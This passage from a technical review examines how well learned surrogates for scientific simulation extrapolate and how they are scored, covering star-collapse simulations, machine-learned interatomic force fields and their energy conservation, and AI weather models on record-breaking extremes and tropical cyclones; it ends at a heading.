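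*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) later reported a wider gap between the combined and single-equation correlations with the error of a longer rollout: 0.84 for three equations together, but 0.09 for the heat equation, 0.46 for a profile carried at constant speed, and 0.06 for the Burgers equation. The combined figure again partly reflects differences between the equations.

A perfectly consistent model can still be wrong. Suppose a ripple halves every second, but a network predicts that it shrinks to a quarter each second. After two seconds the network gives one sixteenth, whether it takes one step or two, while the correct answer is one quarter. Shikhman tested deliberately faulty models of this kind. One with four times the correct diffusion had a forecast error of 5.5% and no semigroup error beyond rounding. Another, which repeated its input, had a forecast error of 7.3% and a semigroup error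 of zero.

Networks with a fixed time step pass this check automatically, since they can only forecast two steps by taking one step twice. The check is therefore uninformative for most of the networks that Li and colleagues tested. It suits models such as Poseidon, which take the step length as an input. It also needs modification if an outside force changes over time or the recorded state is incomplete.

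Training a network to make consistent forecasts did not reliably make them more accurate. For the moving profile, Shikhman compared networks with similar forecast errors and found that a penalty for inconsistency cut the semigroup error by about a third. But on rollouts four times as long as the longest training interval, the forecast error rose from 0.89% to 1.03%. The penalty depends on how much two forecasts disagree, so it can fall even when both become less accurate.

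### Retraining on the network's own states

If a rollout fails because the network reaches unfamiliar states, an obvious remedy is to train it on those states. Researchers run the network, record the states it reaches, use the reference solver to compute the correct next step from each one, and retrain with the added data. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* describes an attempt to do this in a simulation of a collapsing star.

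The core of a massive star collapses until it is as dense as an atomic nucleus, then rebounds in an event called the bounce. In each cell of the simulation, a network replaced the calculation of how neutrinos exchange energy with matter. The researchers counted how many steps the simulation ran before the program's physical checks stopped it.

Before the bounce, the states the network reached were on average 73 times as far from the nearest real data as real states were from each other. Retraining on such states increased survival from 102 steps to 557. After the bounce, the same procedure reduced average survival from 64 steps to 6. Survival fell in all five retrained networks, by factors of 3.9 to 19.

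They suggest that the runs after the bounce were already short and unstable, so the recorded states came mostly from failing simulations. Learning to correct those states made the network less accurate near ordinary states. The remedy's benefit therefore depended on the regime, even though the star, the program and the training method were the same.

The evidence for the deterioration is stronger than the evidence for the improvement, because the figures of 102 and 557 come from single runs and survival in this simulation varies greatly between runs. In one test, two implementations of the same network differed only in rounding, by less than one part in a quadrillion per call, yet one passed 2,000 steps and the other stopped at step 293. Some improvement before the bounce is still likely, because five new networks trained with both the retraining and a penalty on strong responses to small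 disturbances survived between 666 and 1,862 steps there. Reaching the bounce takes about 53,000 steps.

Accuracy on stored data did not help the researchers choose a network. Across fourteen networks, those with larger one-step errors tended to have longer survival (rank correlation 0.73). Networks trained on a narrow set of cells had both larger errors and longer survival than those trained on a broad set. After the researchers controlled for the training set, the correlation was −0.04.

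Whether a simulation ran to the end was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In one run, the exact solver handled every cell whose state looked unfamiliar, which left the network with 0.12% of the cells. The simulation completed all 6,000 steps without triggering any checks, but by the end the density at the centre of the star was 19.9% too low.

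## Molecular force models that predict forces well and simulate badly

In molecular simulation, as in the simulated star, a network replaces one slow calculation in an otherwise conventional program, in this case the calculation of the force on each atom. Researchers usually rank these networks by their average force error, but a 2022 benchmark showed that this ranking could be badly wrong about which networks simulate well. Later work suggests that the average error is informative among networks that conserve energy.

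### From forces to a trajectory

The forces between atoms depend on their electrons. Density functional theory (DFT), the usual quantum-mechanical method, computes the energy $E$ of a given arrangement of atoms. The force on atom $i$ points in the direction in which moving that atom lowers the energy fastest:

$$F_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

Molecular dynamics uses Newton's second law to turn forces into motion. The program divides the force on each atom by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), and computes the forces again. Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, studied a cluster of 149 cadmium, selenium and chlorine atoms. DFT took about 20 seconds per step, so simulating a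 nanosecond would take more than seven months. NequIP, a learned force field, needed 18 milliseconds per step, or five hours for the nanosecond.

A learned force field receives the positions and elements of the atoms and predicts the forces. It trains on arrangements for which DFT has already supplied the answer. The usual score is the mean absolute error over $M$ test arrangements, $N$ atoms and three directions, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å):

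$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{3NM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\alpha=x,y,z}\left|\hat F^{(m)}_{i\alpha}-F^{(m)}_{i\alpha}\right|$$

The test arrangements of atoms often come from the same simulations as the training data, so the average error mostly reflects arrangements that are common in a correct simulation. Errors for rare arrangements, such as two atoms pressed too close together, hardly affect the average.

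Force data also emphasise stiff bonds. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, point out that at a given temperature every vibration has the same average potential energy, but its mean squared force grows with the square of its frequency. For equal masses, a vibration ten times as fast has a hundred times the mean squared force. The slow collective motions that a simulation is often meant to study therefore contribute little to the force data.

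Even a force field that matched its DFT training data exactly would reproduce DFT's mistakes, just as a surrogate can reproduce its solver's. *ILMlip* (2026) notes that the version of DFT used for one large training set considerably underestimates the density of molten alkali halides, the family of salts that includes table salt.

### A ranking that simulation overturned

In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran nine learned force fields on four small organic molecules, liquid water, a small peptide and a solid lithium conductor used in battery research. For the molecules and the peptide, they counted a simulation as unstable once any bond was more than half an ångström from its normal length. For water and the conductor, they judged stability by the radial distribution function, which describes how the density of atoms varies with distance from a given atom. They computed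 physical properties only from the stable part of each run.

These are the results for eight of the models on water, after training on 10,000 structures. The diffusion coefficient measures how fast molecules wander through the liquid, and is given in units of $10^{-9}$ m²/s. Its reference value is 2.3. A dash means the runs were too short to estimate it.

| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable time, out of 500 ps | Error in oxygen–oxygen distribution | Error in diffusion coefficient |
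|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | 0.42 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | 0.30 | – |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulations became unstable after 25 picoseconds on average. DeepPot-SE had eight times the force error, yet its simulations stayed stable ten times as long and gave an almost correct diffusion coefficient. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between force error and stable time, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.3. Models with larger errors therefore tended to last slightly longer, but nine models are too few for this to be evidence of a relation in either direction. Stable simulations could also be inaccurate.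 SphereNet completed every run, but its error in the diffusion coefficient was nearly as large as the coefficient itself.

Force error was a better guide to simulation quality in other systems. On all four organic molecules, NequIP had the lowest force error and completed every run, so choosing a model by its average error would have worked. On the lithium conductor, where most models were stable, the error in lithium diffusion rose almost steadily with the force error, from 0.24 for GemNet-T to about 0.4 for the three stable models with the highest force errors. Atoms in this solid move more slowly than in a liquid or a flexible molecule, which probably keeps the simulation closer to the training data.

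The unstable runs usually collapsed very quickly. A local error moved a few atoms into an arrangement unlike any in the training data, the network predicted an extreme force there, and that force produced an arrangement even further from the data. The failed fluid rollouts broke down in much the same way. Neither smaller time steps nor training on 90,000 structures made GemNet-T's water simulations more stable, although more data almost always lowered the force error.

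The peptide results suggest one possible cause. GemNet-T completed all six of its simulations and GemNet-dT completed none, although GemNet-dT had a slightly lower force error. The main difference between the models is that GemNet-T predicts an energy and computes the forces from its gradient, whereas GemNet-dT predicts the forces directly.

### Forces that do work around a loop

According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), computing forces as the gradient of a predicted energy takes two to three times as much computing time as predicting them directly, and direct models sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks. But directly predicted forces need not be the gradient of any energy.

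When forces are the gradient of an energy, they do no net work on atoms that move along a closed path and return to their starting positions:

$$\oint F\cdot dr=0$$

Physicists call such forces conservative. To see what happens without this property, suppose a spring of stiffness $k$ pulls an atom towards a point, so the true force at distance $r$ is $kr$. One model overestimates the stiffness by 1%. Another has the right stiffness but adds an anticlockwise sideways force of $0.01kr$. The two models have force errors of the same size at every position.

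With the stiff spring, the atom can circle forever, at a frequency 0.5% too high. With the sideways force, each anticlockwise turn at radius $R$ adds work of

$$W=0.01kR\times 2\pi R\approx 0.063\,kR^2$$

The atom's total energy is $kR^2$, half kinetic and half potential, so each turn adds about 6%, and the energy doubles after 11 turns. The sideways error is small, but its effect accumulates because it always pushes in the direction of motion.

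*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) gives a related example in which two models of a two-atom system have identical force errors. One model predicts the energies perfectly, so it has the better energy score, but the forces it predicts are inconsistent with its own energy.

A local check can also reveal non-conservative forces. When forces are conservative, moving coordinate $b$ has the same effect on force component $a$ as moving coordinate $a$ has on force component $b$, so the Jacobian, the table of all these responses, is symmetric. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) adds that a designer can build this condition into a network that predicts forces directly, so direct predictions can be conservative too. Bigi and colleagues measure violations by the size of the Jacobian's antisymmetric part relative to the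 whole. This ratio is about 0.01 for the sideways force above. It was 0.004 for a direct model they trained on water and 0.015 for ORB, a pretrained direct model.

These small asymmetries had large effects. In a simulation that should have conserved energy, their own direct model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, enough to take it from room temperature past boiling in roughly ten picoseconds. ORB, which had not been trained on this water data, heated it about ten times faster. The conservative version of their model kept the water near its starting temperature.

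Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. With the direct model, a gentle thermostat left the water 13 degrees too hot. A strong one that acts on each atom separately removed the excess but slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancels the saving in computing time. Another type, which rescales all the speeds together, brought the mean temperature to within 0.3 degrees of the target but left the oxygen atoms 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. These errors almost cancel in the mean because water has two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen.

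Direct forces can still be useful alongside conservative ones. Bigi and colleagues trained one network to produce both, used the direct forces at every step and corrected them with the conservative forces every eighth step. The results were practically the same as with conservative forces alone, and the method needed only about 20% more computation than direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) takes a similar approach.

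### Energy conservation as a test

Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, argue that test error predicts physical properties much better among models that conserve energy in an actual simulation. Conservative forces are necessary for this but not sufficient, because a simulation advances in finite steps. With the standard integration method and a time step $\Delta t$, the change in energy over a time $T$ is at most

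$$|E(T)-E(0)|\le C\,\Delta t^2+C_N\,\Delta t^N\,T$$

The first term is a fluctuation that does not grow. The second is a drift that stays small only if the energy varies smoothly with the atoms' positions, because $C_N$ depends on the energy's higher derivatives. A network that uses only the nearest few neighbours of each atom breaks this condition, because the predicted energy can jump when one atom replaces another among those neighbours.

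eSEN's developers tested variants of their network by running constant-energy simulations of 100 picoseconds, 81 of metals with a missing atom and seven of molecules larger than any in the training data.

| Variant of eSEN | Force error, crystals (meV/Å) | Force error, organic molecules (meV/Å) | Conserves energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | 6.36 | yes |
| Limited number of neighbours | 44.11 | 6.52 | no |
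| No smoothing at the cutoff distance | 44.69 | 6.33 | no |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | 10.98 | no |
| Finer encoding of distances | 48.29 | 5.40 | only for the molecules |

The direct variant had the lowest force error of the five on crystals, so a developer who looked only at that error would have no reason to reject it.

Energy conservation matters for properties such as thermal conductivity, which depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy. Researchers estimate these derivatives by displacing atoms slightly and dividing the change in force by the displacement. An irregularity of 1 meV/Å in the force causes an error of 100 meV/Å² if the displacement is 0.01 Å, but only 5 meV/Å² if it is 0.2 Å. For a direct model called eqV2, switching to the larger displacement cut the error in the highest vibration frequency from 780 to 50 kelvin (the benchmark expresses frequencies as temperatures).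 The corresponding eSEN model had an error of 15 kelvin at the small displacement.

Fu and colleagues compared test error with thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy, both for published models and for variants of eSEN. They found strong correlations among the models that conserved energy and weaker ones when they included the rest. For example, in published benchmark scores, eqV2 had a lower energy error than MACE, a widely used energy-conserving model (36 against 57 meV per atom), but a higher conductivity error (1.68 against 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 2). A larger eqV2 trained on much more data had an energy error of only 20 meV per atom, but its conductivity error was still 1.77.

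Some scores in the same comparison fit the argument less well. MatRIS, DPA3 and AlphaNet had lower energy errors than MACE, SevenNet and GRACE but higher conductivity errors (0.86 to 1.31, against 0.53 to 0.65). The first three count against the argument if they pass the energy test. Failing the test is also not always serious. Limiting the neighbours or leaving out the smoothing made conductivity predictions considerably worse but had little effect on those for vibrational entropy or heat capacity.

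Researchers also disagree about why models fail. In *From Evaluation to Design* (2026), a network with gradient-based forces could not conserve energy until its developers replaced its abrupt choice of neighbours with a smooth one. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) finds that energy drift depends mainly on how completely a network has been trained, and hardly on the form of the cutoff. A half-trained version of one network drifted more than a hundred times as fast as the fully trained version. Both findings may be right, because they concern different networks and different kinds of abruptness. But a failed test does not by itself show that a model's design is at fault.

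Average test error works reasonably well for comparing models that each derive all their forces from one smooth energy, because these models differ mainly in how accurate that energy is. It is a poor way to compare such a model with one that lacks this structure, because it does not measure whether errors add up along a trajectory.

### Universal force fields in 2026

Universal force fields train on large databases that cover many elements and materials, and users often apply them without further training. Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Mat*, compared 15 of them with 17 DFT simulations of metals, alloys, perovskites, layered compounds and molecular crystals. Models with lower force errors generally had lower errors in the radial distribution function and the vibrational spectrum. From the oldest group of models to the newest, the median force error fell from 166 to 54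 meV/Å, and the error in the vibrational spectrum fell from about 25% to 17%.

This is good evidence that force error is informative for current models, though newer models tend to be better at everything, which strengthens any such correlation. Energy conservation was not essential in these tests, since orb-v2, which predicts forces directly, had one of the three best trade-offs between accuracy and speed. But all the runs used thermostats and lasted only 20 picoseconds. The conductivity score was only weakly to moderately related to the errors in these simulations.

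A model's force error did not predict its pressure error. Models also failed on individual materials. On a platinum-cobalt alloy, UMA-M-P1, one of the newest models, had an error of 21.5% in the radial distribution function, compared with 12.2% for the worst model in the oldest group. UMA's equilibrium atomic spacing differed from the experimental spacing used in the test. Letting a smaller version of UMA adjust the spacing before the simulation restored reasonable pressures.

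Usman and colleagues found a clearer reversal with their cluster of cadmium, selenium and chlorine. They ran each of five models for a nanosecond at 300 kelvin. Allegro had the lowest force error (12 meV/Å) but was unstable, even after they added 95 training structures chosen because its predictions for them were uncertain. NequIP had more than twice the error (28 meV/Å) but completed the run without extra data. MACE, at 24 meV/Å, needed 34 extra structures.

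Allegro and NequIP both derive their forces from an energy, but this did not make force error a reliable guide to simulation stability here. All the original training and test structures came from a single 7.5-picosecond DFT run, so the force error measured accuracy only within that run, while the simulation had to remain stable for 133 times as long. The comparison covers one cluster at one temperature. Because the simulations used a thermostat, they do not show whether Allegro would have passed a constant-energy test.

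### Wrong energies that a simulation conserves

A conservative model conserves the energy that it predicts, which may differ from the true energy. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, give the rate at which the true energy changes when a model drives the motion:

$$\frac{dE_{\text{true}}}{dt}=\sum_i v_i\cdot\left(\hat F_i-F_i\right)$$

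Here $E_{\text{true}}$ includes the kinetic energy, and $v_i$ is the velocity of atom $i$. A force error at right angles to the motion does no work, however large it is. In a simulation of lithium metal in contact with a battery electrolyte, the same atoms were started with the same kinetic energy in two different directions. After a quarter of a femtosecond, the largest force error was 11.6% greater for one starting direction than for the other, but the errors in that case had done 36.1% less work.

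The sign of an error can matter more than its size. In *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used eight universal models to simulate making glassy iridium dioxide by cooling the melt quickly while letting its volume adjust. All eight models gave densities between 1 and 4 g/cm³, compared with 10.04 g/cm³ from DFT, because the simulated material expanded until it resembled a gas.

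A specialised force field reached a density of 10.20 g/cm³, although its errors in energy, force and pressure during the first picosecond of cooling were all larger than those of GRACE, one of the eight. As the material expanded, the specialised model overestimated the energy by up to 0.60 eV per atom, which opposed further expansion. GRACE underestimated it by only about 0.08 eV per atom, but this made expansion easier. The sign of the error therefore decided the outcome, and a mean absolute error discards it. When the researchers held the volume fixed while the material was hot, all the models gave densities close to 10 g/cm³, so they were still usable with a different procedure.

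Other errors concern the shape of the energy surface. *Amorphous materials as a frontier challenge for universal interatomic potentials* (Fragapane and Deringer, 2026) tested pretrained models on amorphous solids, whose atoms have no long-range order. The version of MACE with the lowest energy and force errors produced some of the least realistic structures. For amorphous carbon, several versions predicted a negative average stiffness, meaning the material would assist stretching instead of resisting it. MACE derives its forces from an energy, but this does not ensure that the energy surface has the correct curvature.

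Energy conservation also does not give a model knowledge of chemistry missing from its training data. In the same tests, one version of GRACE had an energy error for amorphous silica about 30 times the natural spread of the energies. Another version, trained on broader data, had an error of 2.3% of the spread. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes a similar contrast within a single conservative model, PET-OAM, which predicted the shear stiffness of crystals more accurately than any other model in the comparison. Its accuracy dropped sharply on molecules and surfaces, which were missing from its training data.

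## Weather models on record-breaking events and in a warmer climate

Every year some places have weather hotter, colder or windier than anything in their records. Forecasts for such days test a learned model on conditions missing from its training data, when a warning is especially valuable. Learned weather models now beat the leading physics-based models on most average scores. Researchers disagree about whether they also do better on record-breaking events, and much of the disagreement is about how to score a forecast of a rare event.

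### Training and scoring on reanalysis

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining historical observations with a physics-based forecasting model. ERA5 covers the globe on a quarter-degree grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. It usually fills the role of the reference solver in both training and scoring.

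GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Its training loss, written out in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), is a weighted squared error over a rollout of $T$ steps. For one starting date it is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{T\,|G|}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j}s_j\,w_j\,a_i\left(\hat x^{\tau}_{i,j}-x^{\tau}_{i,j}\right)^2$$

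Here $i$ runs over the grid cells $G$, and $j$ over variables such as the temperature at a particular height. The weight $a_i$ accounts for the area of the cell, and $s_j$ and $w_j$ for the scale and importance of the variable. During training, $T$ rises from 1 to 12, so GraphCast eventually learns from three-day rollouts.

The usual score for a finished model is the root mean square error (RMSE). Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, define it for any set $I$ of places $s$ and starting times $t$:

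$$\text{RMSE}_I(\tau)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{(s,t)\in I}\omega_s\left(\hat x^{\tau}_{s,t}-x_{s,t+\tau}\right)^2}{\sum_{(s,t)\in I}\omega_s}}$$

The lead time $\tau$ is how far ahead the model forecasts, and $\omega_s$ again corrects for area. In benchmarks, $I$ normally contains every place and time in the test year. The physics-based model in most comparisons is HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid of about 9 kilometres. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 test targets.

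### Records set in 2020

Zhang and colleagues restricted $I$ to records. They defined a separate record for each grid cell and calendar month, so a temperature in July 2020 counts as a heat record if it exceeds every July value for that cell in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica at two times of day.

| Test cases in 2020 | Number of cases | Which did better |
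|---|---|---|
| All temperatures two metres above ground | about 179 million | GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES at most lead times |
| All wind speeds ten metres above ground | about 179 million | All three learned models beat HRES at nearly all lead times |
| Heat records | 162,751 | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times |
| Cold records | 32,991 | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times |
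| Wind records | 53,345 | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times |

Heat records make up about one in 1,100 of the temperature cases, so the RMSE on them could be up to 33 times the overall RMSE (ignoring the area weights). The actual ratio was far below this limit.

HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times and smaller beyond five days. The result was the same for 2018. It also held when Zhang and colleagues tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF analyses as HRES. This test matters because the main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis.

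The learned models mostly forecast heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak. In forecasts two days ahead, this bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. For example, a model that could never forecast above an old record of 38 °C would be 1 degree too low on a 39 °C day and 3 degrees too low on a 41 °C day. HRES had nearly the same error on cold records whatever the margin, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records.

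However, a local record is not always new to the model. A temperature of 45 °C would be a record in London but is common in the Sahara, and the model has trained on data from both places. The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts had also trained on data up to 2019, which may have included weather as extreme as some of the 2020 "records".

### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting test cases by their outcome can reward bad forecasting. A forecaster who predicts a record heatwave every day will have a small error on the days when one occurs, and a test restricted to those days leaves out the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because an honest forecaster would look worse than one who always over-warns.

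Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. HRES's error over all days was comparable to that of the learned models, which rules out constant over-warning. HRES also forecast about the right number of records, while the learned models forecast too few. A model can forecast the right number of events but put them in the wrong places or at the wrong times, as happened with the vortices in Kolmogorov flow, so they also measured precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast). They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various multiples of their usual local variation and recalculated both measures for each shift. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall, for all three types of record and at all lead times. This is stronger evidence than the error on records because the shift compensates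 for a model that is simply too cautious.

Finally, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again did better. Selecting cases this way avoids the dilemma but leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

### Mean forecasts and single runs

Two groups have since argued that the comparison is unfair for another reason. A network trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES computes one of them. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, conclude that the network forecasts milder extremes because it was trained to forecast the mean, and that this need not be a defect.

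Suppose the present state of the atmosphere leads to either 35 °C or 41 °C in five days, with equal probability, and the local record is 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 38 °C, which is below the record. A single physics-based run gives either 35 °C or 41 °C, and an ensemble gives both, each with a probability of one half.

To compare all three, let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and let $y$ be the outcome. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

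$$S_t(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\right)^2dz$$

where the last term is 1 if $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score depends only on the forecast above the threshold $t$, but researchers average it over all days, so false alarms count. Without a threshold it is the ordinary continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common measure for ensembles.

| Forecast | RMSE when 41 °C occurs | How often it predicts a record | Average score above 40 °C |
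|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (38 °C) | 3.0 | never | 0.50 |
| Single run (35 °C or 41 °C) | 4.2 | half the time | 0.50 |
| Ensemble of both | 3.0 for its mean | always, with 50% probability | 0.25 |

The example supports only part of the objection. Forecasting the mean explains why the learned models predict too few records, but not why their errors on records are larger than those of HRES. On the days when 41 °C occurs, the single run also averages 38 °C, so it has the same bias as the mean forecast, and its scatter makes its RMSE worse. The same is true of any single run that is a fair draw from the possible outcomes and uses the same information as the mean forecast. HRES's lower error on records must therefore have another cause. HRES may have better information about such days or run warmer, or the learned models may damp extremes more than an ideal mean forecast would.

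Some evidence supports each of these. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases, whereas a random draw from the ensemble would be above it about half the time. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that the strength of damping varies more with the training procedure than with the type of network. AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, showed almost no damping in the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, but in cold spells such as the 2021 Texas freeze, all the models damped the extremes considerably by the fifth day.

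Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, directly examined how much information forecasts contain. For every place and lead time, they converted each single forecast into a distribution of outcomes, based on what had followed similar forecasts. The only constraint was that a higher forecast must not give a lower distribution. A model that always forecasts 3 degrees too low on hot days is not penalized, because the conversion corrects the error.

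By the score above, GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 beat those of HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time. But the score measures what a forecaster could extract from GraphCast's output, and a user who reads the raw temperature would still miss records. The researchers also fitted the conversion on the same year they scored. By their counts, places with heat records had about three each, which is little data for learning what a forecast near the record means. In a separate check with Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted the conversion on earlier years, and the ranking at the 1st and 99th percentiles stayed largely the same.

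Their parallel test for 2022 started all the models from the same analyses and scored them against the same analyses. HRES had the best score at short lead times but no consistent lead later. The learned models mainly missed records, while HRES mainly gave false alarms, and recalibration can correct most of the difference between the models. HRES therefore seems to have had some real advantage in the first days, which fits the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, while much of its remaining lead on records came from the learned models forecasting extreme values too rarely.

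### Ensembles on record heat

Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the question of what a single forecast represents. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two learned Google DeepMind ensembles, GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both in its raw form and after a standard statistical correction.

Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the raw ECMWF ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A simple correction to the ECMWF ensemble improved its score by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement. The corrected ensemble also missed as few records as WeatherNext 2. Depending on the lead time, 39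 to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9 to 16% for the corrected ensemble.

The ranking depended on which data the forecasts were scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned ensembles, which had been trained further on operational analyses, clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against those analyses. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and at some lead times ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records. The learned ensembles did better again when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's ensemble for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and each learned ensemble missed about half of the station records, while ECMWF's missed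 62 to 63%.

This is good evidence that learned ensembles can beat a physics-based ensemble on record heat, but it covers only one year and one variable, and temperature varies more smoothly than wind or rain. Wessel and colleagues conclude that any weakness in extrapolation did not make these forecasts worse than ECMWF's, but they do not rule out such a weakness.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of extreme weather forecasts and reached a more cautious conclusion. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tended to estimate the intensity of events better. They found few studies of record-breaking events, and physics-based models did better in those. They did not include preprints, so this last finding does not take into account the ensemble results for record heat.

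### Training without strong cyclones

In all of these tests, the training data may have contained something similar to the event. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

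The researchers used FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that needed little enough compute to train many times. The air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so they removed from the training data every global state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. For a control set, they removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong storms. Another set excluded strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and another only in the North Atlantic. With the full data, that made five training sets, and they trained five networks on each.

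The test storms were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with a central pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. Networks trained on the full or the control data forecast their strengthening fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from networks trained without strong storms, cyclones strengthened until their central pressure neared 988 hectopascals, then almost stopped strengthening, with pressures barely falling below 980. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

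These networks predicted Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a Category 3. Yet their RMSE was similar to that of the networks trained on the full data, both for global weather and for tropical weather. They were also similarly accurate on weaker cyclones and on storm paths, which depend mostly on the surrounding winds, so a forecaster who had only these scores would have had no reason to prefer one network to another.

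The training data included pressures below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics, where winter storms often reach them, but this did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The networks did benefit from training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean. Those trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast that the Western Pacific test storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and matched the full-data networks on 3 of 13. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms showed similar transfer.

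The 2024 rainfall in Dubai may be a natural example of the same ability. GraphCast predicted the amount well, although it was unprecedented there. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of a 2025 study of the event by Sun and others, a model may be able to forecast an event that is new to a region if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. The study's title calls this "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation. One successful forecast is much weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, but it shows why forecasting a local record is an imperfect test of extrapolation.

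Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward pull of the pressure difference in a cyclone roughly balances the forces that act outwards on the rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. In the forecasts it failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the networks trained on the full data did no better than those trained without strong storms. The full-data networks had therefore learned to forecast strong cyclones without learning how wind and pressure are related in them. So the missing balance probably did not cause the other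 networks' failure to extrapolate, and enforcing the balance might not help.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same general way, but nobody has repeated the experiment with a newer model such as GenCast. Other extremes, such as heatwaves, may be easier to predict from weaker examples.

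### Newer models on 178 cyclones

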